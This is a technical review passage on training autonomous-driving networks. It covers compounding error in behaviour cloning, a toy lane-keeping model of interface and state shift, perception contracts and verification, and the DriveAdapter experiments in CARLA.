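Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A linear policy set the steering from the screen pixels five times a second. When all the training laps came from a human, adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. With DAgger, collecting one lap per round, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert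 had always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings had no example of what to do when standing next to one.

Driving planners show the same weakness even when perception plays no part. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave a small planner the positions of nearby objects directly. The same planner scored 32 out of 100 after behaviour cloning and 87 after closed-loop training.

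DAgger is awkward to use with people because, as Spencer and colleagues note, the human must keep giving precise, quick commands to a vehicle that doesn't respond to them. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) consider it unsafe to let a car learn from its errors on real roads and unethical to deliberately expose it to dangerous situations there, and they recommend simulators.

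### When copying is enough

Behaviour cloning often works much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Spencer and colleagues explain this by sorting problems into three regimes.

In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, so enough data drives $\varepsilon$ to zero and removes the extra cost. In the hard regime, the network can't copy the expert exactly, perhaps because the cameras miss something the human noticed, and its errors lead to some states the expert never visits. No amount of recorded driving helps, and the $T^2\varepsilon$ cost is unavoidable without an expert who can answer questions.

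The regime between these, which Spencer and colleagues call "Goldilocks", also rules out exact copying. But here the expert does visit every state that the learner reaches, if only occasionally. Suppose that no state is more than $C$ times as common in the learner's driving as in the expert's. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most

$$\min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon).$$

With $C = 10$ and $u = 1$, the running example gives 1, a tenth of the original worst case. With $C = 100$, it gives 10, the same as the original worst case. Spencer and colleagues also show that in this regime a simulator can reduce the cost to the order of $T\varepsilon$ without further help from the expert. The simulator shows which states the learner reaches, so training can correct for the difference between those states and the recorded ones.

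They suspect that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime. Tesla is in effect betting that they are right by relying on the volume and variety of its customers' driving, since somebody in a large fleet will have been in nearly every position a car can be in. One reason for doubt is that extra driving is mostly more of the same. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) cloned an expert driver in the CARLA simulator and found that adding demonstrations brought diminishing returns and could even worsen performance in unfamiliar surroundings. They explain that a few simple behaviours dominate real driving, so variety grows more slowly than the number of hours.

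The other reason is that even when the recordings include the position the car has drifted to, the human's action there may be the wrong one to copy. A human whose car is 0.8 metres off the lane centre is often changing lanes on purpose. A planner that outputs the average human action for that position would learn to correct too weakly, or even to keep moving outward, unless its other inputs show that the driver meant to leave the lane.

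Errors can also compound without the car being in an unusual position. In an example from Spencer and colleagues, a car learns to stop at yellow lights with its own previous action as one of its inputs. In the recordings, a driver who is braking was nearly always braking a moment earlier, so the network learns to rely on the previous action, a form of shortcut learning. Once it brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input that leads it to brake again at the next step.

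*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenges the quadratic dependence on drive length. It studies behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it assigned a lower probability to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, and the network can represent that rule, the number of recorded drives needed grows linearly with the length of the drive. Earlier work had shown this only for interactive methods such as DAgger.

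The reason is easiest to see with a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert. Take a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a drive with probability $p$. The chance that it still matches the expert throughout $n$ recorded drives is $(1-p)^n$. So $n$ drives will very probably rule out every candidate whose $p$ is much larger than $\log|\Pi|/n$. A candidate that survives departs from the expert on at most about that fraction of drives, and each such drive costs at most $T$ extra, so

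$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \lesssim \frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The older analysis had $T^2$ in place of $T$ because it allowed a per-step error rate as high as $\log|\Pi|/n$ and also assumed that every error spoiled a different drive. Both can't be true of a policy that matches all the recordings. If the drives become twice as long, keeping the extra cost the same takes four times as many recordings under the older analysis and twice as many under the new one.

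This does not change the earlier arithmetic. A policy with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ whose errors are spread thinly over 100-step drives can still incur an extra cost of 10. Foster and colleagues changed the estimate of how small the error will be after training on a given number of drives. They also showed that under these conditions an interactive expert gives no general advantage, which considerably weakens the case for DAgger.

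These conditions may not hold for driving. Human drivers aren't deterministic, since at the same yellow light one will brake and another will carry on. For experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable, although growth becomes linear again if mistakes are recoverable in roughly DAgger's sense. A human driver also hears sirens and feels the road, so a camera-only network may be unable to represent the human's policy. Foster and colleagues think that interactive training probably does help in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

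### Steering is a continuous quantity

The bounds so far count how often the network disagrees with the expert. That makes sense if the only choice is between braking and accelerating, but a steering angle is a real number. If the expert steers 3.20 degrees and the network steers 3.21, they disagree, so this method would count even an excellent network as wrong at nearly every step. The size of the difference matters, and so does whether it grows.

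Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's error can grow exponentially even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a push dies away exponentially fast. In the problems they construct, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors while driving than on the expert's data, by a factor exponential in the number of steps. For example, if each deviation is 10% larger than the one before, an error of 1 millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

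Imitation can fail badly even in a stable system. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems and has too little data to tell which one it is in. Each system's expert keeps that system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well destabilises one of the two. If the system is unstable to begin with, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that only watches an expert can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

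These are also deliberately constructed worst cases. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, its shortfall against the expert did not grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid the blow-up. Plain behaviour cloning avoids it if the expert's data is sufficiently spread out around the usual path. More complex policies can too, including diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually removing noise, and policies that commit to several actions at a time.

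In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that two of these measures work. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to a sequence of actions. If the system is stable on its own, a small error shrinks during the sequence, and the policy has fewer chances to react in ways that enlarge it. The researchers observe that a low-level controller that tracks a target position makes a robot stable in this way. By the same reasoning, a driving network that outputs waypoints should have an advantage over one that outputs steering directly.

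In traffic, a car can't follow a three-second plan without checking for changes, because a pedestrian may step out after one second. Driving systems therefore usually follow only the start of each path before planning again, which gives up much of the protection that chunking offers. Lin and colleagues also warn that changing how often the car plans and how far ahead will not necessarily close the gap between open-loop and closed-loop driving, unless the network gets useful feedback on its actions.

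The other measure is to add a small random error to each of the expert's actions during recording, so that the data shows how the expert recovers. Zhang and colleagues show that fixed random noise is enough, without repeatedly asking the expert what to do, and that it works even if the system isn't stable by itself. The noise changes the training data but not the network, and it has the same purpose as DAVE-2's shifted images, which also change only the data.

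### A lane-keeping example

A toy car makes it possible to see interface shift and state shift separately. Let $y$ be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres. At each step a crosswind pushes the car outward by $d$. Perception reports an offset $\hat y$, and the planner steers back by half of it:

$$y' = y + d - 0.5\,\hat y.$$

The car settles where the correction equals the push, at $\hat y = 2d$. Suppose a separately trained perception module underestimates every offset by a fifth, so that $\hat y = 0.8y$. With a push of $d = 0.1$ metres a step, the car settles 0.25 metres from the centre. Joint training either corrects the estimate or teaches the planner to steer harder for a given estimate, and the car then settles at 0.20 metres. This removes all 5 centimetres that the interface shift had added.

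Suppose the human drivers who recorded the training data felt the wind through the steering wheel and countered it early, so the logs contain no offset above 0.3 metres. Suppose also that a network trained on these logs treats every larger offset as 0.3 metres. The jointly trained network's estimate is exactly right on recorded frames, so an open-loop test would show no error.

Then the wind picks up and $d$ rises to 0.2 metres. The planner can hold the car only if the reported offset reaches 0.4 metres, which never happens. The jointly trained car can correct by at most 0.15 metres a step, so once it is past 0.3 metres it moves outward by 0.05 metres at every step. The modular car can correct by at most 0.12 metres and moves outward by 0.08. If both start at the lane centre and the tyres touch the lane line at an offset of 0.8 metres, the modular car touches it after 8 steps and the jointly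 trained car after 12.

Different training data fixes this. If the jointly trained network also trains on offsets of up to 1 metre, its estimate no longer saturates at 0.3 and the car settles at 0.4 metres.

| Training | Push of 0.1 m a step | Push of 0.2 m a step |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, offsets up to 0.3 m | settles at 0.25 m | drifts out 0.08 m a step |
| Joint, offsets up to 0.3 m | settles at 0.20 m | drifts out 0.05 m a step |
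| Modular, offsets up to 1 m | settles at 0.25 m | settles at 0.50 m |
| Joint, offsets up to 1 m | settles at 0.20 m | settles at 0.40 m |

Joint training removes the scale error in both columns but not the saturation. The modular car trained on wide offsets drives less accurately than the jointly trained car with narrow data, but in the stronger wind only the modular car stays in its lane. In the terms of Spencer and colleagues, the narrow logs put the car in the hard regime, because the network can't sense the wind as the human did and the human never visited the offsets that the network reaches. The wider data moves the car towards the Goldilocks regime.

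Joint training helps a little with the wind. For pushes between 0.12 and 0.15 metres a step, the jointly trained car settles at an offset within the range of the logs, while the modular one slowly leaves the lane. The two faults interact even here, because a planner that underestimates its offset drifts farther and reaches the edge of its data sooner.

A modular design makes it easier to collect training data from a wider range of states. To train perception on an image taken 0.8 metres off centre, engineers need only a measurement of where the camera was, whereas training a planner by imitation on the same image requires knowing what a good driver would do there. This helps only if the planner can handle the larger offsets. A simple rule like halving the offset does so automatically, but a learned planner may not.

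Real networks can fail much as the toy car does. In an illustration from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), an end-to-end network trained by behaviour cloning starts close to the road's edge, steers back too weakly and leaves the road.

The toy's numbers are invented. It assumes that the network's response saturates at 0.3 metres, but a real network might extrapolate correctly to 0.5 metres or respond more erratically. Real perception errors aren't a fixed 20% either, and the toy has no other drivers whose reactions could create further unfamiliar states. Which fault matters more depends on how often the car is pushed further than it can correct. If the wind never pushed it more than 0.12 metres a step, neither car would leave the range of its logs, and joint training would fix everything that was wrong. If strong gusts were common, the 5 centimetres would hardly matter.

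## The view that losing explicit interfaces makes the shift harder to check

In the lane-keeping example, an engineer can find the saturated estimate before the car leaves its lane, because perception passes the planner a number in metres. If a tape measure shows that the car is 0.6 metres off centre and perception outputs 0.3, the error is 0.3 metres. Safety engineers and specialists in formal verification, which proves properties of programs, worry most about losing this check. They can accept that joint training makes a car drive better and still object that when modules exchange learned features, nobody can measure an error between the camera and the steering wheel, so a shift may stay hidden until the car drives badly.

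### Two contracts and the bound they give

A contract is a checkable promise at an interface that the output will stay within a stated bound if the input meets a stated condition. The magazine Nautilus gives the example of a faulty speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who knows this can avoid speeding by keeping the needle at least 5 miles per hour below the limit.

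For the toy car, perception's contract could be that the estimate $\hat y$ is within $E$ metres of the true offset $y$ whenever the car is within some distance $B$ of the lane centre. The planner's contract could be that, given such an estimate and a push of at most $D$ metres a step, a car within $B$ of the centre is still within $B$ after the next step. To find a $B$ that works, write the estimate as the true offset plus an error, $\hat y = y + e$, and put it into the steering rule:

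$$y' = y + d - 0.5(y + e) = 0.5y + d - 0.5e, \qquad |y'| \le 0.5|y| + D + 0.5E.$$

If $|y| \le B$, the new offset is at most $0.5B + D + 0.5E$, which is at most $B$ when $B \ge 2D + E$. With errors of up to 0.2 metres and gusts that push the car by up to 0.1 metres, the smallest such $B$ is 0.4 metres. A car that starts within 0.4 metres of the centre stays there, whatever order the gusts and errors come in.

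Neither contract gives this result alone, since perception's contract doesn't cover steering and the planner's contract assumes a good estimate. Together they give it one step at a time. If the car is within 0.4 metres now, perception's contract guarantees an estimate good enough for the planner's contract, which keeps the car within 0.4 metres at the next step. The same reasoning then applies to each later step.

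Engineers can also use the bound to decide where to test perception. The human drivers in the example never went more than 0.3 metres off centre, but the car may reach 0.4, so perception has to pass at 0.4. The jointly trained network passes, because its saturated estimate of 0.3 is wrong by only 0.1 metres. If the wind can push the car by 0.2 metres a step, $B$ rises to 0.6. An engineer who parks the car 0.6 metres off centre still gets an estimate of 0.3, and this error of 0.3 metres breaks the contract. On the road, the same fault took the car to the lane line in 12 steps. Because the offsets to test come from the bound and not from the recordings, the method can catch state shift as well as interface shift. After engineers retrain perception on wider offsets, they need to repeat only the perception test.

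A fixed limit of 0.2 metres is stricter than it has to be. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, define a perception contract by its effect on the driving. It is a set of pairs, each consisting of a true state and an estimate, such that a controller acting on the estimate keeps the vehicle inside a safe set of states. For the toy car, with the lane line at 0.8 metres and pushes of up to 0.2, the loosest such contract that limits only the size of the error is

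$$|e| \le 1.2 - |y|.$$

Perception can be wrong by 1.2 metres in the middle of the lane without putting the car over the line on the next step, but by only 0.4 metres at the line. The saturated estimate satisfies this looser contract only up to an offset of 0.75 metres, so a test at 0.6 metres would miss the fault. Engineers who want to use the looser contract have to test the whole lane.

Astorga and colleagues prove that the vehicle is safe if perception meets its contract in every state the vehicle can reach and their model of the vehicle and road allows for everything the real ones can do. Existing tools can prove the controller's part of the argument, but engineers can only test perception's part, because nobody can formally specify which camera images correspond to which state of the world.

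### When the interface is a learned vector

Suppose perception instead passes the planner a vector $z$ of learned features. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and build a second network, whose perception multiplies the features by $A$ and whose planner first undoes the multiplication:

$$\tilde f(o) = A f(o), \qquad \tilde g(z) = g(A^{-1}z), \qquad \tilde g(\tilde f(o)) = g(A^{-1}A f(o)) = g(f(o)).$$

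The two networks steer identically on every image, including images from states that nobody recorded, so their open-loop and closed-loop scores are the same. But the statement "the first feature is never off by more than 0.2" can be true of one network and false of the other, because $A$ may multiply that feature by a thousand. A bound on $z$ therefore has no physical meaning. $A$ can also mix features, for example by replacing lane offset and heading with their sum and difference, and then no single feature is the offset in any unit. Training often penalises large weights, which favours some scales over others, but not metres in particular. In a modular stack, engineers define the offset as a distance in metres, so a perception module that multiplied it by a thousand would be wrong.

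Engineers could train a decoder to read the offset out of $z$, put the contract on the decoder's output, and check that output with a tape measure. But the plan need not depend on the decoded offset, just as UniAD's plan need not depend on its list of detected cars, so the offset could be perfect while the car steers off the road.

Without a defined quantity at the interface, several routine safety practices have no reference value to compare against. On a modular car, software can compare the camera's lane offset with one computed from a map and satellite positioning, and raise an alarm when they differ by more than 0.2 metres. On a car with learned features, it can check only whether $z$ resembles the values seen in training. Some statistical distances are unaffected by rescaling $z$, but they measure how rare a value is, not how wrong it is. For example, a lorry painted in an odd pattern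 might produce very rare features but still lead to a good plan.

Finding the cause of a fault also gets harder. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida quotes Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, who calls finding the cause "just short of impossible" with an end-to-end system. He also expects such systems to malfunction more often, because they can learn shortcuts from high-dimensional data that a module with a small, defined job could not.

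Updates raise a similar problem. Ullrich and colleagues explain that fixed interfaces let engineers replace one part of a stack without securing the whole system again, provided the new part meets its specification. Joint retraining can change what every feature means, so the planner's old test results no longer apply. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, went further. He told Yoshida that if Waymo rebuilt its cars on end-to-end learning, they would be completely different vehicles, and any claim that the earlier safety record carried over would be suspect.

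Koopman would like a middle layer that people can "wiretap". Yoshida also reports a talk by Mathias Pillin of Bosch, who wants to keep separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but train them end to end, so that the interfaces adapt during training. When an audience member asked how interpretable these interfaces would be, Pillin gave no clear answer. An interface that adapts freely is open to the rescaling problem, even if the blocks it connects have separate names.

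### How much testing a car needs

Safety engineers normally check software against written requirements. In slides on autonomy and machine learning, Koopman (2018) points out that learned software has no requirements and no design that anyone can inspect. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, say that the requirements are implicit in the training data. The same complaint applies to the learned detector in a modular stack, but an explicit interface gives engineers somewhere to write a requirement for the detector, such as the 0.2 metres above.

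Koopman and Wagner also suggest using conventional software to monitor the car at run time. Koopman's slides describe specifying a region of safe behaviour and triggering a safety response when the system leaves it. Engineers can put such a monitor around an end-to-end network, and Waymo (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every path its system proposes. But a monitor that checks for obstacles needs some readable information about where they are.

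Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) quantify this worry in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* by the number of examples needed to check a system. Both worked at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems. Distinguishing a system that fails on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples from one that fails on $2\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, because a tester with far fewer will probably see no failures from either. If the target is one failure in a hundred million, the test needs roughly a hundred million independent examples, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say is unavoidable for an end-to-end system.

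With separate modules, they argue, a tester can multiply probabilities. For the car to hit a vehicle that it failed to detect, several things have to go wrong together. The vehicle must be in a dangerous position, the camera system must miss it and the radar system must miss it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call such events approximately independent if each is at most $c$ times as likely, given the others, as it is on its own. In their example, three events have a probability of about one in a million each and $c$ is 1.1, which gives

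$$(1.1 \times 10^{-6})^3 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-18}.$$

Testing can bound each factor separately. By their formula, if an end-to-end system handles ten million random examples without a failure, we can be 99.9% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in a million. If none of the three component events occurs in the same ten million examples, the bound on the probability of all three happening together is below $10^{-16}$.

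The result depends heavily on $c$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think a car should miss dangerous vehicles less often than others, because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to detect, while unusual vehicles mostly appear at the side of the road. But in closed loop, a missed detection can cause the dangerous position. Suppose the planner keeps its distance so well that an ordinary vehicle is dangerously close on one frame in a thousand. A vehicle that perception keeps missing might be dangerously close on one frame in ten, because the planner does nothing to avoid it. By Bayes' rule, missed vehicles are then 100 times as common among dangerous vehicles as among vehicles in general, so $c$ is 100. This is state shift again, since the car brings itself close to the vehicles it cannot detect. Even with $c = 100$ for all three events, the bound is only $10^{-12}$. But thick fog could make several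 detectors fail at once, and three failures together would then be almost as likely as one.

Their bound on the whole system also includes the probability that the car fails although every module worked. They assume this is close to zero and give the example of a tyre suddenly exploding. Critics of hand-written interfaces would count many more failures in that term. A mattress on the motorway, like the ball in the residential street, may belong to none of the detector's classes, so perception can satisfy its contract while the car drives into the mattress. An interface that lists free space instead of classified objects would handle the mattress but still leave out the meaning of the scene. Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads with similar free space. One is a motorway with a queue in the next lane, where the car can reasonably use the space. The other runs between a school and a waiting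 school bus just after lessons end, where a careful driver would slow down. Checking the accuracy of the free space would not distinguish these cases.

Ullrich and colleagues add that checking modules one at a time is not enough when prediction and planning depend on each other. If the forecast of another driver depends on the car's own plan, and the plan depends on that forecast, each module can meet its specification while the two behave badly together.

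Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also claim that training end to end can take exponentially more examples than training with meaningful modules. Later theory on a related question finds a smaller gap. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that reach an answer through a series of steps. If the training data include every step, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. If they include only the answer, it can grow in proportion to the number of steps, but no faster. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where the final answer is trivial to learn but the individual step is hard. The driving equivalent would be a detector trained on distinctions the planner never needs. Neither work is about driving, and neither changes the $1/\varepsilon$ argument about validation.

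### Contracts for real perception networks

Astorga and colleagues applied their method to a small simulated electric vehicle that follows lanes using LaneNet, a lane-detection network. Because a simulator can put the camera anywhere, they could easily take 24,144 images from positions and headings spread evenly over the lane. They divided the positions and headings into 40 regions and looked for a contract in each. A learning program proposed a rule about which errors to allow. A solver then searched for an allowed error that would take the vehicle out of its safe set, and returned any it found to the learning program as a counterexample. With the more detailed rules and a safe set that tolerated small errors near the lane centre, they found a contract for all 40 regions when the vehicle's speed could vary a little, but for only 33 when the speed was constant.

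In 10 of the 40 regions, some of LaneNet's errors were already unsafe. These errors were worst when the vehicle was near the edge of the road and pointing away from the centre. LaneNet often failed there and the controller drove off the road, so a real network showed the same fault as the toy car. On 800 new simulated drives, the contracts classified 99.9% of the estimates correctly in the safe regions but only 88.6% in the other 10, where they mattered most.

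A contract can also reveal an error before it does any harm. In one image, LaneNet mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road, so the controller held its heading when it should have steered right. The vehicle stayed within its safe set at low speed, so a monitor that checked only the driving would have missed the error. The estimate still violated the contract because the same error would be unsafe at a higher speed. However, this check requires the true position, which is available in a simulator or on a specially equipped test track but not on an ordinary road.

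*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposed a way around this, which is to invert the contract so that it maps an estimate to the errors or true states that could have produced it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, let a car act on the riskiest of these states. They tested combined cruise control and lane keeping in 54 CARLA scenarios that varied the road, the weather and the controller. All 54 runs were safe with true measurements, but 45 were unsafe with LaneNet and a vehicle detector, all of them in fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the corrected drives by only 2.8% on average.

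In the other 12, the logs showed that the true state had at some point fallen outside the set the inverted contract gave, so the guarantee did not apply. These failures bear on the common objection that a contract tested on recorded states may fail on the states a car reaches. Miao and colleagues learned their contract from about 5,000 examples, collected over three hours while a safe controller drove. They don't say whether the 12 failures came from positions the safe controller never reached or from errors that the contract fitted badly even in familiar positions. A bad fit in familiar positions is quite possible, since the true state fell inside the set on only 91.2% of their held-out data.

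### Guarantees for the whole vehicle

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the yes-or-no contract with probabilities. They studied TaxiNet, a network that estimates a plane's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway from a camera image. Boeing uses it in an experimental system for keeping aircraft on that line. They divided the taxiway into five strips and counted how often TaxiNet mistook each strip for another over 11,108 images. They then put these error rates into a simple model of the plane and its controller and used a program to calculate the probability that the plane would leave the taxiway.

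TaxiNet placed the plane in the correct strip on 84% of images from the centre, but on only 36% from the outermost right strip and 25% from the outermost left strip. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute its better performance on the line to training images that mostly follow the line. When the plane is in the outermost right strip and points straight ahead, TaxiNet reports it as centred with probability 0.24 and reports its nose as turned left with probability 0.304, according to the published error rates. The model of the loop treats these errors as independent, so both happen on about 7% of steps in this position. The controller then steers right to correct the heading, and the plane leaves the taxiway.

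Because the error rates are separate for each strip, the calculation accounts for a plane drifting into strips where TaxiNet performs poorly. It assumes that the distribution of images from each strip stays the same, so it doesn't account for new lighting or a new airport. The method doesn't need access to TaxiNet's internals, but it does need outputs that a person can compare with the truth, so it also supports the case for explicit interfaces.

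Other methods don't need a readable output. The toy car's contract could instead require the steering correction to be within 0.1 metres of half the true offset. This gives the same bound of 0.4 metres, and rescaling $z$ does not affect it, because steering has a physical unit in any network. Losing the interface therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee, but it changes what the tester has to know. For the toy car, a tape measure gives the true offset. In real traffic, somebody would also have to specify the acceptable steering and braking for every scene.

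*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) avoids writing such a specification by computing the starting states from which the whole loop, from image to action, ends in failure. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) verified image-based controllers using a generative network that produces the camera image for a given position, so an analysis can treat the generator and the controller as one function from position to action. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that this kind of abstraction has no proof that the generated images cover everything a real camera would record.

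Regulators also judge the whole vehicle. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, examined Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first approval framework for automated driving systems. The framework restricts where the cars may drive, tests their overall behaviour in chosen scenarios and monitors them after they go on sale, but doesn't evaluate how individual components work. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty about these systems and leaves the public as subjects in a continuing experiment. Koopman is similarly concerned about relying on tests, and James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, reports a June 2026 talk on that theme.

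Verification has gone furthest in settings with few moving objects. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Their method identified conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the system unsafe. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) started with a wide range of lighting and snow conditions for a simulated landing and narrowed it until they could prove that the aircraft would converge on its approach path.

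Their guarantee for perception is statistical. With a stated confidence, the estimate falls within the contract on at least a chosen share of samples. Even if that share were 99.9%, a car making ten estimates a second would break its contract about once every 100 seconds, although many breaches would be harmless.

Traffic is a bigger obstacle. If a car's state is described by four numbers and an analyst tries 100 values of each, there are $10^8$ states to check, and one more vehicle raises this to $10^{16}$. An explicit interface doesn't reduce this number, because the proof of the planner's contract has to cover the other vehicles too. It does help with the images, because engineers can test perception without running the planner. But Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, expect full formal verification of perception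 to remain difficult for the foreseeable future. Better proof software would not be enough, because there is still no definition of which images the world can produce.

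## Whether the gain comes from joint training or from a wider interface

An end-to-end network usually trains its modules together and gives its planner learned features, which can carry more information than bounding boxes. Either difference from a modular stack could explain why such networks cope with perception errors. UniAD's ablation can't separate the two, since every version in it is a single network that plans from learned features. The distinction matters to anyone who wants a contract at the interface between modules. If the extra information accounts for most of the gain, engineers could keep training modules separately and pass richer data alongside the readable output.

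### One planner and two maps

*DriveAdapter*, by Jia, Gao and colleagues, provides the cleanest closed-loop measurement of interface shift. It uses Roach, a privileged planner that already drove well in the CARLA simulator. Roach reads a top-down map of the scene whose binary layers mark where the simulator has put vehicles, lanes or traffic lights. It was trained by reinforcement learning over millions of steps of its own driving, so its training data included the states its own actions lead to. State shift therefore can't explain much of what follows.

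On Town05 Long, a CARLA benchmark of long routes with staged hazards such as jaywalking pedestrians, Roach scored 74.2 out of 100. Jia and colleagues then trained a perception network, built from two of the strongest models of the time, to predict the map Roach takes as input from four cameras and a lidar. When they fed the predicted maps to the unchanged planner, its score fell to 8.9.

The car completed 93% of the average route, but its infraction multiplier was 0.09. Under the older CARLA scoring, hitting a vehicle multiplied the score by 0.6, so 0.09 is equivalent to hitting nearly five vehicles per route. The predicted maps had blurred lanes, incomplete vehicles, and sometimes the wrong traffic light state, while Roach had trained only on perfect maps.

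Two faults could explain the fall. Roach may misread a blurred map that still contains the necessary information, as the forecasting model did when Xu and colleagues gave it predicted maps, or the map may have lost that information. Perception errors also cause some of the fall through state shift. Jia and colleagues' repair of the interface helps to tell the two faults apart.

### Repairing the interface with adapters

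They kept Roach frozen and put a small trainable network, called an adapter, after its layers. Let $H_i$ be the output of Roach's layer $T_i$, with the predicted map as $H_0$. Let $F_i$ be the raw bird's-eye features from the perception network, resized to fit that layer. The adapter $A_i$ combines them, and the next layer of Roach reads the result:

$$\hat H_i = A_i(H_i, F_i), \qquad H_{i+1} = T_{i+1}(\hat H_i).$$

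The raw features contain what the perception network extracted from the sensor data before converting it into a map, and may include traces of vehicles that the map leaves out.

A feature-matching loss trains each adapter to make $\hat H_i$ resemble what Roach's layer would have produced from the true map, which reduces the shift in the planner's internal values at each layer. The system needs the true map only during training. An action loss compares the final steering and speed commands with those of a better driver, which combines Roach with hand-written rules for cases such as emergency braking and scores 87.0. The error passes back through Roach's frozen layers to adjust the adapters. Jia and colleagues switched off the feature matching on frames where the rules had overruled Roach, since reproducing Roach's features there would reproduce its mistake.

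They then removed parts of the design one at a time and drove each version on the same routes.

| Version tested on Town05 Long | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Infraction multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted map, no adapters | 8.9 | 93.2 | 0.09 |
| Full DriveAdapter | 61.7 | 92.3 | 0.69 |
| Without raw features | 34.8 | 82.3 | 0.43 |
| Without feature matching | 45.4 | 69.1 | 0.66 |
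| Without action loss | 47.1 | 90.5 | 0.52 |
| Without switching off bad matches | 56.9 | 85.4 | 0.65 |
| Planner trained too | 49.0 | 73.2 | 0.72 |

Using the predicted map had lowered Roach's driving score by 65.3 points. Adapters that saw only that map recovered 25.9 of them, so a good part of the loss came from Roach using the map's information poorly. Raw features recovered another 26.9, which suggests that the map had dropped useful information. The adapters left 12.5 points unrecovered, or about 25 if the fair comparison is with the rule-assisted driver that supplied the training data. This split is rough, because driving scores aren't additive and the adapters also learned from the rules, which Roach alone never had.

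Most of the loss at this interface was therefore recoverable, and passing more information across it made the largest single contribution to the recovery. PARA-Drive (Weng et al.) reports the same result in open loop from replacing boxes with queries.

Training Roach along with the adapters made the car drive worse, which seems odd if joint training teaches a planner to tolerate perception errors. Jia and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Their recordings contain 189,000 frames at two per second, about 26 hours of driving, and learning to copy those actions overwrote skills that Roach had acquired over millions of steps of trial and error. The resulting car had fewer infractions but finished less of its route, as did the version without feature matching. Jia and colleagues link that version's trouble to the "inertia" problem, in which a driver trained by imitation learns to move when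 nearby cars move, because they are easier to see than the traffic light, and then stays stopped indefinitely at an empty junction.

This is evidence against imitation more than against joint training in general. Continuing to train Roach with reinforcement learning on predicted maps might have adapted it without the forgetting, but would have been slow because the simulator has to render camera images at every step. The planning error was also useful for training, since the score drops by 14.6 points without the action loss. DriveAdapter uses that error to train the layers between perception and planning but leaves the planner unchanged.

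### Handing over at a deeper layer

In another experiment, Jia and colleagues left out the adapters and trained the perception network to predict the output of one of Roach's internal layers, which they fed into the next layer. The score rose from 8.9 with the map to 16.0 when the network predicted the output of the second convolutional layer, 19.0 for the fourth, 36.9 for the sixth and 39.0 for the single vector that follows the convolutions. The researchers suspect that errors build up less when fewer layers remain.

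Another possible reason the deeper handover helps is that its training target is closer to the driving decision, even though a vector is smaller than a map. A network that learns to draw a map is penalised equally for a wrong pixel on a parked car 40 metres away and for one on the car in front, while a network that learns to predict Roach's deeper features is penalised for differences that affect Roach. A student trained to copy the final commands, with no part of Roach left in it, scored 39.2 but completed only 61% of its route, against 100% with the vector.

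None of these versions came near 61.7, and they all give up the readable map that DriveAdapter keeps. When Jia and colleagues trained on about ten times as much data, a version with an extra output for the planned path improved from 65.9 to 71.9, and the map helped them trace most of the gain to better detection of red lights. Some of the remaining failures are unrelated to the interface. The car sometimes stopped too far behind the line and then collided with a neighbouring car when both pulled away, and Roach does the same when it drives on the true map.

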